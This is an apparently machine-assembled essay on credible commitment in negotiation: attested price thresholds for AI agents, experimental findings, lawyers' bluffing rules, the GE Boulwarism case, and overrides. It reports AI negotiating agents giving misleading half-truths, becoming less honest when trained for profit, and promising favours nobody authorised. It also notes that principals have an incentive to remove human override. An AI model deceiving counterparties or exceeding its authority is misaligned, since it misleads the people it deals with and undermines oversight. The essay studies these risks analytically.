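As with a seller's bond, the penalty has to be large enough. The responder gets nothing if she refuses an offer, so her minimum binds her fully only if the penalty is at least as large as that minimum.

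Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty large enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offer more to responders who did. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were especially likely to choose a partial commitment.

Responders may choose a small penalty to keep a deal possible if the proposer also has a firm minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the proposer's minimum, and the results suggested that this was not the main reason. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, the later version of the study found that this information did not change responders' commitments. Whatever the reason, many people with a commitment device will not use it at full strength. Principals who set up their own agents may behave similarly, for example by asking for an override.

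People may also need time to recognise that commitment gives them bargaining power. *The bargaining power of commitment* (2015) reports an experiment with a hawk–dove game, which has the same structure as Chicken. Participants did not recognise this power in the first round, but with repetition, those who could send threats learned to profit from them. Many also lied strategically, which cost them bargaining power.

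In the laboratory, owners of firms have also been slow to use commitment. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners of two competing firms each chose whether to pay their manager for profit alone or to add a bonus for sales. Theory predicts that owners will add the bonus, because a manager rewarded for sales competes harder, which should make the rival hold back. Owners rarely added it, and they were right not to. A commitment helps only if the other side reacts to it, and managers facing a rival with a different contract reacted less than the theory predicts.

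Private information could make commitment riskier, because the side that commits may ask for more than the other can give. In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model that predicts fewer agreements when one side commits and each side's costs are private. The two sides negotiated contributions to a public good, which benefits both whoever pays for it. The predicted effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for people who do not only maximise their own payoff. The result is too weak to show that commitment is safe when the seller is guessing the buyer's value.

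### Sending someone else to bargain

The proposer in an ultimatum game needs no commitment device, since her offer is already final. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, still found that her share rose both when she had to use a delegate and when she could choose to. They conclude that delegation must help for some reason besides commitment. The responder may be less willing to punish a proposer by refusing an offer that someone else made.

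As Chlaß and Miettinen summarise the study, delegates helped either side when the counterpart could observe the delegates' incentives. When the proposer could not observe them, a responder with a delegate got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers.

The proposers in the experiment assumed that hidden delegates were soft, whereas Koçkesen and Ok's argument about secret contracts gives a proposer reason to suspect that a hidden delegate is tough. If buyers also assume that software agents are soft, a seller who sends one without proof of its threshold could do worse than if she had bargained in person.

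Some people also pretend to delegate. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), a proposer could let a third party decide, or decide himself and blame the third party. The responder could not check which he had done. A significant share of proposers decided themselves but claimed to have delegated. Similarly, a seller may blame her agent for a price that she can change herself. A buyer who insists on the agent's signed contract has some protection against this.

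Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining Through Agents*, studied delegation to explain why people who negotiate face to face in a laboratory nearly always find the available gains, while real negotiations often break down. They attribute the difference to the use of agents, who usually conduct real negotiations in place of the principals. If they are right, experiments in which people bargain for themselves understate the risk of impasse for a seller who sends an agent. Language models, however, have so far tended to agree too easily.

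### When the other side is a machine

A buyer may object to dealing with a machine before hearing its price. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei et al., 2022) reports an ultimatum game with 480 participants, in which responders could choose to face a human proposer, a human with an AI decision aid, or an AI system acting for a passive human. Most chose a human, and responders demanded more money to reach a deal with the AI system. The great majority of those who expected to earn the most from the AI system still avoided it.

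The responders could avoid the machine by choosing another proposer. A buyer can do the same when there are several shops to choose from, but not when they want one particular used bicycle. The study also predates the wide use of AI assistants, and people who now use them every day may mind dealing with a machine less.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people acted as retailers and language models as suppliers. The bargaining had many of the same patterns as bargaining between people, but the models behaved stably only when they were told the minimum profit to accept. In a separate comparison, Kirshner and colleagues found that language models were more inclined to agree than people are.

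### What language models do with a firm counterpart

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows how strong this inclination can be. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations against each other over a supply contract, in which the buyer knew more than the seller about demand. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did.

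In the TERMS-Bench tests, models with a stated price limit almost never closed a deal beyond it. In the supply negotiations, models had to work out from formulas whether a contract was profitable, which is probably why the weaker ones failed. A model that cannot tell which contracts would lose its side money can hardly judge when to walk away from a firm demand.

The experiment also shows that models respond to what they know about the other side's position. Each agent's instructions stated how patient both sides were, meaning how much of a deal's value each would lose with every further round. These patience figures accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents split the surplus that the experiment's design could explain. The experimenters told both agents the figures. In a real negotiation, a principal could write any figure into her agent's instructions, whatever she would really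 lose from delay, so the other side would need some reason to believe it.

The split also depended on the model. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. For the $60 good, those shares would mean prices of $84, $80 and $72. If the buyer's agent would pay a committed seller $95, the commitment would add $11 to the price with OpenAI's models and $23 with Alibaba's.

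In their TERMS-Bench tests, Zhang and colleagues ran three simple programs alongside the language models. Each program gave up a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. When a deal was possible, the program that gave up 30% each time won 39% of the surplus, while the program that gave up only 1% won 27% and closed fewer deals. Holding out did not help here, but the programs had no way to prove that they would hold out, and the simulated counterparts followed a formula that could not have taken such proof into account.

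Most of the language models won the least surplus from counterparts that combined aggressive bargaining with threatening language. The counterpart's words never changed what it would accept, yet every model won less when those words revealed its attitude than when they were neutral. The loss ranged from about 1% to 6% of the surplus, or up to $2.50 of the $40. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly language led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them negotiate badly. So a seller's agent might gain a little just by sounding firm, without making a commitment.

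Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models bargain better when given more information about their counterparts, which bears directly on what an attestation could do. They calculated a near-optimal strategy against those counterparts and measured how far each model fell short of it. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's possible limits, urgency and attitudes closed only 1% of the gap, while telling it the true values took it past the calculated strategy. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, gained little from either.

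The stronger models can use a known limit on the other side much better than they can use odds. If a buyer's agent fully trusted an attestation of the seller's threshold, it would no longer have to guess that threshold. A capable agent would then probably stop haggling and pay $95 if that suited its principal, while a weak one might keep asking for $80.

Albayaydh and Zhao's experiments suggest that a model won't necessarily follow its incentives. They tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did this in all 30 trials, while the other usually bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. In a bargaining task, a program that checked each offer against the rules before passing it on made both models' results less variable, though the evidence is thin, with only 30 trials per condition. The surrogate-goal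 experiments, in which models often gave in to pointless threats, also suggest that models may not follow their incentives.

### Whether agents believe a proof

The models in TERMS-Bench had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them, but a buyer's agent that receives an attestation has to decide how much to trust it. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, using agents that played the inventor in the NDAI design. Such an agent has good reason to reveal its idea if it believes the enclave is secure.

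Bottazzi and Park gave ten models ten inventions each. They ran every combination five times under each of four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much of the invention each agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was in an enclave | 0.445 |
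| The same statement, and a check that passed | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and a check that failed | 0.091 |

On average, a bare statement raised disclosure by almost half, and a successful check added only 5% to that. But the effect of a successful check varied widely between models. Seven revealed more than they had on the statement alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.237 to 0.640. The other three revealed less, and GPT-4o's disclosure fell by 71%. A failed check cut disclosure in all ten models, by between 40% and 99%. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models reliably recognise danger but not safety.

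The experiment was a simulation in which no agent ran in an enclave. The check was a tool that returned "true" or "false", so the models had no signature to examine. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of trust. A model might disclose less out of general caution, or because the mention of a security check brought up the risk of leaks. However, an earlier trial by the same researchers also had a poor result. Language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a simulated enclave.

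If agents treated price thresholds in the same way, some buyers' agents would believe a seller who merely claimed to be bound to $95, and her proof would add little. Others would become more suspicious when they saw a valid proof. A failed check lowered disclosure well below its level when agents were told there was no enclave, so a seller with an expired certificate might get a worse price than one who had never claimed to be committed. The buyer can avoid much of this by having ordinary code verify the attestation and pass only the result to the model, although the model still has to act sensibly on it.

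None of these experiments gave an AI agent the choice between meeting an attested price threshold and losing the deal. The evidence on that choice is indirect and comes from people who faced enforced minimums and from models that learned about limits or enclaves separately. Bottazzi and Park's design could test that choice with few changes. A buyer's agent would face the same $95 demand with no proof, a valid attestation or a failed one, and the experimenters would count how often it paid and how long it haggled first. They would also need to repeat the test with several models and with different instructions about fairness, since both could change the result.

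## Honesty and fairness toward the other side

Suppose the buyer has checked the seller's attestation and asks why her price is so high. The language model that speaks for her answers, "I can't go below $95." This is literally true if the good is locked under her agent's key. But the buyer may infer that she paid nearly $95 for the good, or that someone else has offered her that much, when neither is true.

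### A true threshold and a false reason for it

A buyer who cares only about his own gain will pay $95 whatever the reason for the threshold, so the misunderstanding does not change what he does. It matters more to a buyer who cares about a fair split. If he knows the good is worth $60 to her, he may use graded refusal and accept $95 only about 57% of the time. If he thinks it is worth $90 to her, $95 looks like an even split of a $10 surplus, and he accepts every time. He may also stop looking for a cheaper seller if he thinks anyone selling such a good would have similar costs.

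The seller can avoid this by having her agent say that it will refuse less than $95 and, if the buyer asks, that she chose the figure. She does not have to reveal that the good is worth $60 to her, since bargainers ordinarily keep their valuations private. But she deceives the buyer if she gives a false reason for the figure or encourages him to believe one.

Language models are prone to this kind of half-truth. *Used Car Salesbots?* had a separate model grade the honesty of bargaining agents from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for full honesty, with 1 for statements that were misleading but technically true. When an agent knew both reservation prices and its counterpart knew only its own, the five models tested averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. Despite misleading buyers, the better-informed sellers got only 28% to 42% of the surplus, mostly because they gave in to ambitious offers. Training agents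 to earn more won them better deals but made them less honest, so a seller who picks the most profitable agent may also get one that invents reasons for her threshold. False reasons can also lose a sale. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) that involved a false claim about costs, the seller rejected a price that would have gained it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, and there was no trade.

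Other statements are false however the buyer interprets them. The seller might say that nobody can change the rule, even though she can load a new version, or that the buyer can buy only through this agent, even though she has a second one waiting. The attestation could be valid in both cases, and she would be using it to make the lie more believable. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that act for employees, classifies similar behaviour as deceptive. One agent led the others to believe that its employee was unavailable at 4 p.m., although she could have moved her commitment at that time.

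Agents may also make promises they have no authority to make. In 31 of 180 cases in *Trilemma*, an agent offered another agent a favour that no employee had authorised, such as a review or an "I owe you one". Claude Opus 5 did this in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A seller's agent could similarly promise free repairs that aren't in the acceptance rule's contract template. A buyer who relied on that promise would pay $95 and get less than he expected. It would be safer for ordinary code to state the terms in fixed wording and for the model to add nothing to them.

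### What lawyers may say about a client's limit

American legal ethics rules allow lawyers to bluff about how much their clients will concede. Model Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association (ABA), on which most states base their own rules, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to the ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game*, the ABA's ethics committee decided in Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006) that a lawyer in a negotiation may ordinarily play down a client's willingness to compromise. The committee called such remarks "posturing" or "puffing", which the other side would not be expected to rely on. But a lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost the employer $100 per employee when it would cost only $20.

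Another of the committee's examples, quoted in the law blog post *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)*, is close to an attested threshold. A company's board has authorised its lawyer to settle for more than $50. He may say that the company does not wish to pay more than $50, but he may not say that the board has formally disapproved any higher figure. Both statements are meant to convince the other side that $50 is the limit, but the second describes a vote that never took place. Loading a rule into an enclave is also an event that either happened or didn't, so a false claim about it resembles the lie about the board.

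The blog post goes further and argues that lawyers should be able to rely on what the other side says about its bottom line. The board example supports relying on statements about a lawyer's authority. It gives less support for relying on stated bottom lines in general, because the committee permits most bluffing about a client's position.

State rules on lawyers' truthfulness vary. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* distinguishes a stated settlement position from a "specific, verifiable false claim", such as a wrong cost figure. Minnesota's rule is stricter because it forbids any false statement of fact, material or not. Under the official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, partly true but misleading statements can also be misrepresentations. A lawyer there would be wise not to say "my client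 can't go below $95" in a way that suggests $95 is a cost.

The committee tolerates bluffing because it assumes that nobody relies on bluffs. A seller who attaches an attestation wants the buyer to rely on what she says, so she cannot excuse a false claim about the rule's price, scope or duration as puffing.

Unproven bluffs might become more harmless if proof were cheap, because buyers would learn to ignore claims that came without it. Software may be slower to learn this than lawyers are. In the *Used Car Salesbots?* tests, agents that did not know the other side's reservation price were slightly too trusting when the other side knew theirs. They scored between 2.25 and 2.69 on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 4 meant complete trust. A tolerance that suits two experienced lawyers may therefore be too generous when the listener is a language model. (These rules bind only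 lawyers in any case. A person selling a used bicycle has to worry about the law of fraud instead.)

A negotiator can follow all these rules and still get a result that seems unfair. In a summary quoted by the Oregon State Bar, the committee reports that some commentators think a lawyer should not accept an unconscionably unfair result even when it favours the client, while others regard deception as inherent in negotiation.

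### Coercion or a price tag

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the problem of how to stop AI negotiators from falsely claiming principled commitments, and the separate problem of how to judge whether a deal is justifiable to each party. An attestation helps only with the first, and only partly, because it can prove that a rule exists but not that the rule is based on a principle.

People who see commitment as coercion would point out that the buyer could have expected to pay $80 before the seller loaded her rule. She has arranged for both of them to lose the sale unless he pays an extra $15, without improving the good or offering him anything in return, and she would regret the arrangement if he refused. On this view the rule is a threat, and proving that she is bound by it only makes the threat more effective.

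People who compare the rule to a posted price would reply that the seller owns the good and the buyer has no right to it at $80. If he walks away, he still has everything he had before they met, unlike a robber's victim. Shops routinely refuse to haggle, and their customers pay the posted price or leave. A firm price also saves both sides the trouble of making demands they don't mean.

One side compares the $95 with the bargain the buyer would otherwise have struck, and the other compares it with his position if he had never met the seller. Either comparison can be the more reasonable one, depending on the buyer's situation.

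The seller's threshold works much like a price tag when the buyer can get the same good elsewhere for $88, because it gives her little power over him. The comparison fits badly if he has no alternative and cannot wait. Suppose his basement is flooding and a pump is worth $500 to him tonight. An ordinary shop would have set its price before it knew about the flood. A seller who learns of it and then sets a threshold of $495 still leaves him no worse off than if she didn't exist, but many people would call that exploitation.

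Fairness also depends on whether he could have made the same commitment. If both sides have enclaves and he chose not to use his, he has little reason to complain that she used hers. If only she has one, she gets the larger share because she has equipment he lacks.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents arranged meetings, does not treat firmness alone as coercion. In its persuasion condition, an agent held out for its principal's preferred time but would change its position for something that "genuinely changes the picture". In its coercion condition, the agent could not concede, propose alternatives or discuss the merits, and it had two tools for putting operational pressure on the other side. 44.7% of the coercion runs ended without a deal, partly because the researchers mistakenly stopped them after 8 turns instead of 12. An attested threshold puts no operational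 pressure on the other side, but like the coercive agent's position, it cannot change in response to a good argument.

### General Electric's one firm offer

American law requires employers and unions to bargain with each other in good faith, so courts have had to decide when this kind of firmness goes too far. The best-known test of a firm-offer policy is *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York.

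After a 1946 strike forced General Electric (GE) into a settlement that it later called a "debacle", Lemuel Boulware, one of its vice presidents, devised the approach that became known as Boulwarism. The company researched what its employees wanted and what it could afford, made a single "fair, firm offer" and advertised it to them through newspapers, letters, radio and television. It promised that it was holding nothing back. It would correct the offer if the union pointed out facts it had missed, but not merely because the union disagreed. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, observed that the technique seemed able to reach the same results as ordinary haggling more efficiently.

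In 1960, GE was negotiating with a union that represented about 70,000 of its workers. The union asked GE to delay publicizing its offer until they had discussed it, but GE announced it the next day. Shortly before the contract ran out, a union negotiator proposed moving some of the money in the offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. GE's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The workers went on strike, and the union gave in after less than three weeks.

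GE had in effect used its reputation as a commitment device. The court voted two to one to uphold the labour board's finding that the company had not bargained in good faith. It held that an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about his firmness that he is "himself unable to alter a position once taken". The court added that an employer cannot escape the duty to bargain in good faith by going on a long vacation and leaving his negotiator with instructions not to budge. An attested agent has such instructions, so an employer who sent one to bargain with a union would probably breach that duty even without an advertising campaign.

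The court also said that an employer may make his best offer first, talk to his employees during negotiations and decline to make concessions. He may therefore reject every counteroffer, provided he makes a serious attempt to reach agreement and could still change his mind.

Judge Waterman, who agreed with the decision, thought GE was entitled to make a firm offer and stand by it. In his view, GE went wrong by advertising firmness as a policy in its own right, because its pride and reputation then kept it from changing its position. This reasoning is a problem for attestation, which works only if the other side knows the agent won't change its position.

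Judge Friendly dissented on this point. He argued that the court's rule would also apply to a union that wins a good contract from one employer and announces that it will take no less from the others, a practice nobody had thought illegal. Such a union is much like the one in Schelling's example, whose leaders bind themselves by raising their members' expectations. Friendly also doubted that GE had bound itself, since it had changed several terms, including an insurance exclusion that the union particularly disliked. The majority considered most of the changes minor.

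All three judges agreed that GE had broken the law by withholding cost information. When the union asked how many workers would have benefited from one proposal, GE's negotiator answered, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent." The court relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about a company that claimed a raise of more than 2½ cents an hour would put it out of business. The Supreme Court had held that a claim important enough to use in bargaining needs some proof. By that standard, a seller who blames her costs for a $95 threshold should have to prove the costs as well as the threshold.

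Two strangers trading a used good have no such duty to each other, unlike an employer and a union, who are legally required to deal with each other and cannot easily find other partners. But the court's objection to an offer that cannot respond to new facts makes sense outside labour law too. Suppose an inspection finds a crack that reduces the good's value to $85 for the buyer and $50 for the seller. Under her rule, the seller must still refuse any price below $95, so they lose a $35 surplus for a reason unrelated to bargaining. She could prevent this by having the rule lower the threshold when an independent inspector signs a report of damage. This would weaken the commitment only slightly, since the buyer cannot produce such a report whenever he likes.

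### Rules a marketplace could adopt

Any rule about commitments needs someone who can enforce it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared environments, where several organisations' agents operate under agreed rules, from open ones with no central authority. A shared marketplace can make its members follow a code of conduct, but on the open internet buyers have to set their own conditions for dealing with an agent that has made such a commitment.

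A marketplace could require every committed agent to display a short standard notice stating who can change the rule, when it ends and whether the owner can sell in any other way. Buyers would no longer have to search the code for this, and the most serious lies would clearly breach the marketplace's rules. Disclosing the expiry date does encourage buyers to wait, as sellers may object, but a seller who needs to hide the date is relying on the buyer's mistake. A better objection is that the marketplace can check only its own records, so it would not know if the seller also advertised the good elsewhere. If the notice also had to say that the seller chose the $95 herself, some buyers would refuse out of resentment, and sales that would have benefited both sides would fail.

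Equal access to attestation would answer the complaint that only one side can commit. The marketplace could offer enclaves and standard rules to everyone, which would help people who lack the expertise to set up their own. However, this could reduce the two sides' combined gains. If the seller can commit to $95 and the buyer to $65, and each randomises over whether to commit, each expects a gain of only $8.75. Compared with a market where only the seller can commit, the buyer is $3.75 better off, but the two sides together are $22.50 worse off. The marketplace should therefore offer the tools with a default clause that settles clashes between thresholds.

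The marketplace could go further and ban unconditional thresholds, so that every rule had to contain such a clause. This would prevent many deadlocks, but a buyer who had made no commitment would still pay $95. Sellers could also evade the ban by adding a condition that no real buyer would ever meet, so the marketplace would have to judge the substance of each rule.

A ban would also prohibit harmless rules, such as a $60 floor that only protects the seller from a careless agent. The marketplace could exempt floors that match a seller's reservation price, but it would need evidence of that price, and many sellers have no such evidence. For ordinary goods with several sellers, disclosure seems enough, because a buyer who dislikes a firm price can go elsewhere. The case for a ban is stronger for urgent purchases from a single seller, like the pump for the flooding basement, because even a buyer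 who understands the rule has no real choice but to pay.

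## When a principal should want its agent to commit

A seller who can prove that her agent will walk away from any offer below $95 may earn $15 more than she would by haggling, or she may lose a sale she would have been glad to make. Whether she should commit the agent to this rule depends on five things: the chance that the buyer has committed or will commit, how well she knows his limit, whether she can sell only through the agent, what she may learn before the rule expires, and whether she will deal with him again.

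### Weighing the gain against the lost sales

If haggling would bring $80, and the buyer is free to pay $95 and values the good at that much, the rule earns her $15 more than haggling. If he has already bound himself to pay at most $65, she loses the $5 she would have gained by accepting his price. If he can't pay $95, she loses whatever she would have gained by haggling, which is $15 if his limit is $90 and they would have split the gains evenly.

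Write *c* for the chance that he has committed and *m* for the chance that he is free but can pay only $90. She should load the rule if

15(1 − *c* − *m*) > 5*c* + 15*m*.

With *c* at 10% and *m* at 20%, the left side is $10.50 and the right side is $3.50, so the rule is worth $7 to her. With *m* at 50%, it loses her $2. Overestimating what the buyer can pay costs her three times as much as meeting a committed buyer, so she should usually worry more about misjudging his limit than about whether he has committed.

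The other three inputs also affect this calculation. Without exclusivity, the buyer can wait for her to come back, and most of the $15 disappears. The chance *m* must account for everything that might happen before the rule expires, such as an inspection that finds a crack. If she will meet the buyer again, she should also subtract what she may lose later because of his resentment.

A conditional rule adds a clause that settles clashes at $80. This earns her $20 when she meets a committed buyer who has the same clause. But a buyer who sees the clause in time may set a $65 limit just to trigger it, which costs her $15. If *s* is the chance of that happening, she gains on average from the clause when 20*c* > 15*s*. If *c* is 10%, *s* must be below about 13%.

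| | Shop with thousands of buyers | Person selling one house | Two firms that need each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other side commits | Low for any one customer | Low | High |
| Knowledge of its limit | Good on average | Poor | Good |
| Exclusivity | Easy | Hard | Partial |
| Later information | Useful for the next customer | Very valuable | Valuable when costs change |
| Dealing again | Sometimes | Almost never | For years |
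| Best choice | Unconditional, for a short time | None until the final stage | Conditional |

### A shop facing thousands of buyers

The shop doesn't know what the good is worth to any one customer, but it can learn how values are spread. That is enough to justify a firm price, because the shop loses little when one customer walks away if the price is right on average. Suppose values again run evenly from $60 to $140 and the shop can replace each unit for $60. Its best price is $100, which earns an average of $20 per visitor. Riley and Zeckhauser show that a firm price remains best when there are many units to sell, and also when the seller is still learning about demand. The shop should therefore change its price only between customers, as it learns more about demand.

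A short commitment is therefore enough. If the shop sets $120 by mistake, it earns $15 per visitor instead of $20. With 200 visitors a day, a rule that expires every night limits the loss to $1,000, while a rule that lasts 30 days could cost $30,000.

The shop should leave out the clause for clashing thresholds. Customers' purchasing software would soon start loading a low limit to trigger it, so *s* would be high. Firm prices also save the shop from writing instructions about who deserves a discount. Riley and Zeckhauser add that firm prices prevent salesmen from colluding with buyers.

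Whether the shop needs an attestation is less clear. The economist Jack Fanning cites a 2014 result by Board and Pycia that a seller behaves as if she had committed when buyers can gain by leaving the market. Suppose some customers refuse $100 and wait for a cut. The shop has no reason to cut further than it must to sell to the least keen of them, so that customer gains no more by waiting than by leaving now, and leaves. The same then applies to the next least keen customer, and so on until nobody is waiting and the shop has no reason to cut its price. If the theory is right, a shop whose customers can buy elsewhere can rely on an ordinary price tag.

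Large buyers can be in the same position. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Walmart uses negotiating agents from Pactum for minor purchases from thousands of suppliers. Losing a few of them over a price cap would hurt Walmart much less than it would hurt those suppliers.

### A person selling one house

A house seller can't average her mistakes over thousands of sales, and she learns a good deal about the market after she lists the house, so she may do better to wait before committing to a price. Suppose a property company will pay her $400,000 at any time. Other buyers will pay $460,000 if the market is strong and $420,000 if it is weak, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she irrevocably commits at the start to refuse less than $460,000 from those buyers, she gains $60,000 over the company's offer half the time, or $30,000 on average. If she commits to $420,000 instead,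 she gains a certain $20,000. If she first spends a month finding out which market she is in and then sets a firm price, she gains $40,000 on average, less the cost of the month. At $3,000 a month, she is $7,000 better off on average than if she had committed to $460,000 at the start.

*Optimal Selling in Dynamic Auctions* (Zeithammer, 2005) describes a seller who holds a series of auctions and can either adapt to what she learns about demand from early prices or give up that learning and commit to all her selling decisions at the start. House sellers do adapt. For *Bargaining over Residential Real Estate*, Merlo and Ortalo-Magné built a dataset of English house sales that records every change in the listing price and every offer made before the sale. A seller who had committed to her decisions on the first day could not have changed her price in response to an offer.

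Riley and Zeckhauser's case for a firm price is also weaker here because they assume a seller who cares only about her average profit. That is reasonable for a shop but not for someone whose house is most of her wealth. A homeowner would also struggle to prove exclusivity, since she can normally sign a sale herself.

For most of the sale, then, the house seller is better off with private limits and a way to change them. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a simulated user, gives each agent a mandate with two thresholds that determine which offers it may accept alone and which it must ask about. The seller's agent could accept $450,000 or more on its own, ask her about lower offers down to $420,000, and refuse anything below that. She can also tell it how patiently to bargain, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds that choosing this well raises a principal's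 payoff. Unlike a threshold, this instruction can be changed the next morning.

Whether the seller should commit depends on the value of later information, so the answer can change once there is little left to learn. If the survey is complete and two buyers are still interested, committing to a firm price for 48 hours may be worth the trouble, provided her lawyer can make it binding.

### Two firms that depend on each other for a part

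Suppose a supplier makes 1,000 parts a week at a cost of $60 each, for a manufacturer that values them at $100 each. At a price of $80, each firm gains $20,000 a week. If the manufacturer accepted a $95 threshold, the supplier would gain another $780,000 in a year. But if the manufacturer would otherwise have stayed for five more years at $80, the supplier would have gained $5.2 million over those years, ignoring interest. The supplier should therefore expect to lose from the higher price if it creates more than a 15% chance that the manufacturer leaves afterwards.

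Even if he can't leave, he can adopt a rule of his own before the next contract. The prospect of dealing again is the deciding factor in this case because it makes such a counter-commitment likely. It also makes a conditional rule more attractive than it is for the shop. The firms could agree that if their thresholds are incompatible, last year's price continues, adjusted by a published index of material costs, and deliveries go on while they talk. Two firms that know each other well may need no rule at all if they agree as quickly as Dutta predicts for such bargainers.

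An exit fee can deal with events the firms did not foresee. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts between software agents that either side can leave by paying the other a set penalty. Suppose the supplier has promised a batch for $80, can make only one, and has a one in four chance of a rival offer of $150. If she can't leave the contract, each side gains $20. With an exit fee of $30, she takes the rival offer when it comes and gains $60 after paying the fee, while the manufacturer receives $30. Her expected gain rises from $20 to $30, and his rises from $20 to $22.50.

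When either party can leave a contract by paying a fee, one that wants to leave may wait, hoping the other will leave first and pay. Sandholm and Lesser prove that such contracts can still raise both sides' expected gains. Their result applies to leaving an agreement already made, not to refusing to make one. The fee must also cover the real harm. If a missing batch would stop the manufacturer's assembly line, a $30 fee is far too little.

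### What the principal gives up with her override

All three principals face the same drawback. A threshold binds only if the principal can't override it, so she can't correct it either. If the seller types $950 instead of $95, her agent refuses every realistic offer until the rule expires. If the dealer goes out of business and the good is then worth only $40 to her, the agent still refuses $94. Being able to step in is valuable even to tough negotiators. In one takeover described in *Possibly Final Offers*, the bidder firmly announced a final offer and later raised its payment in shares by another 10%.

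*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments by AI systems can prevent recourse in high-stakes situations. It adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. In the running example, the seller gets $80 if she keeps her override and $95 if she gives it up, so she has a $15 incentive to remove human control.

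The report's main example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation more believable, but once it was triggered there would have been little chance to stop it. Keeping an override does not guarantee safety either. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

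Selling a used bicycle does not call for the same caution, but the general case for correctable agents still applies, because AI agents misread instructions and their owners may notice only after the agent has acted. Reid and colleagues recommend that a person approve any irreversible or high-value transaction and that marketplaces allow time to cancel one. They also recommend devices that let agents make enforceable promises. These recommendations can conflict, because if the seller must approve each refusal, the buyer has a reason to try to persuade her.

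Much of the conflict goes away if the principal gives up only the power to authorise a sale below $95, as the threshold requires. She can keep the power to stop the agent, correct its language model's output, or veto a sale at $95, provided that stopping the agent doesn't unlock the good early. None of these powers would help a buyer hoping to pay $80. People who want correctable AI mostly want to be able to stop it from doing something, and this design lets them.

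However, switching the agent off doesn't help when the refusal itself causes the harm. If the supplier's agent won't sell, the manufacturer's factory stops, and shutting down the agent only prolongs the stoppage. *Multi-Agent Risks* therefore calls for rules about where AI commitments are appropriate and which kinds are acceptable. One sensible rule would forbid rigid refusals in the sale of essential supplies.

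### Limiting the damage

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it also reduces what the principal can gain from the threshold. It therefore suits the shop, which needs each price to hold only briefly, better than a seller whose buyer can easily wait.

A narrow scope limits the effect of the mistake. The rule can cover one good and one buyer, and leave the delivery date to the principal. It can also make exceptions for particular events, such as an inspector's report of damage. But Sandholm and Lesser point out that people can't foresee everything that might happen, that a list of events soon becomes unmanageable, and that one side may lie about events only it can observe.

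She could instead keep the option to leave her own rule for a fee. Calabuig et al. (2004) model a seller who can commit and later revoke the commitment at a cost. They find that she always benefits from being able to commit, even if that cost is low, and that deals are delayed only when it is high enough. For ordinary goods, a moderate exit fee may therefore be better than an irrevocable rule, although she should expect a lower price.

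Informed consent addresses a different danger, that the principal doesn't understand what she has given up. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* sets out an agent's duties under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. They include loyalty, candour and staying within the authority the principal has granted. Before loading the rule, a candid agent would tell her, "If someone offers $94, I will refuse, and you won't be able to accept it before Friday," rather than rely on a setting labelled "firm negotiation".

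Even a well-informed principal may change her mind, so her consent to a commitment is weak evidence of what she will want later. The simulated users in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* tighten the agent's mandate partway through in 30% of situations. A committed agent could obey a seller who raises her threshold, since it would still refuse the low offers it promised to refuse, but it could not obey a seller who sees a $94 offer below her threshold and decides to take it.

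### Protecting people who negotiate badly

Some people are better off without the override. Suppose a seller hates arguments and usually ends up accepting $65 for the $60 good. A threshold of $75 would triple her gain, from $5 to $15, and still leave the buyer a gain of $25. Someone who can already get $80 by haggling would gain nothing from the same threshold.

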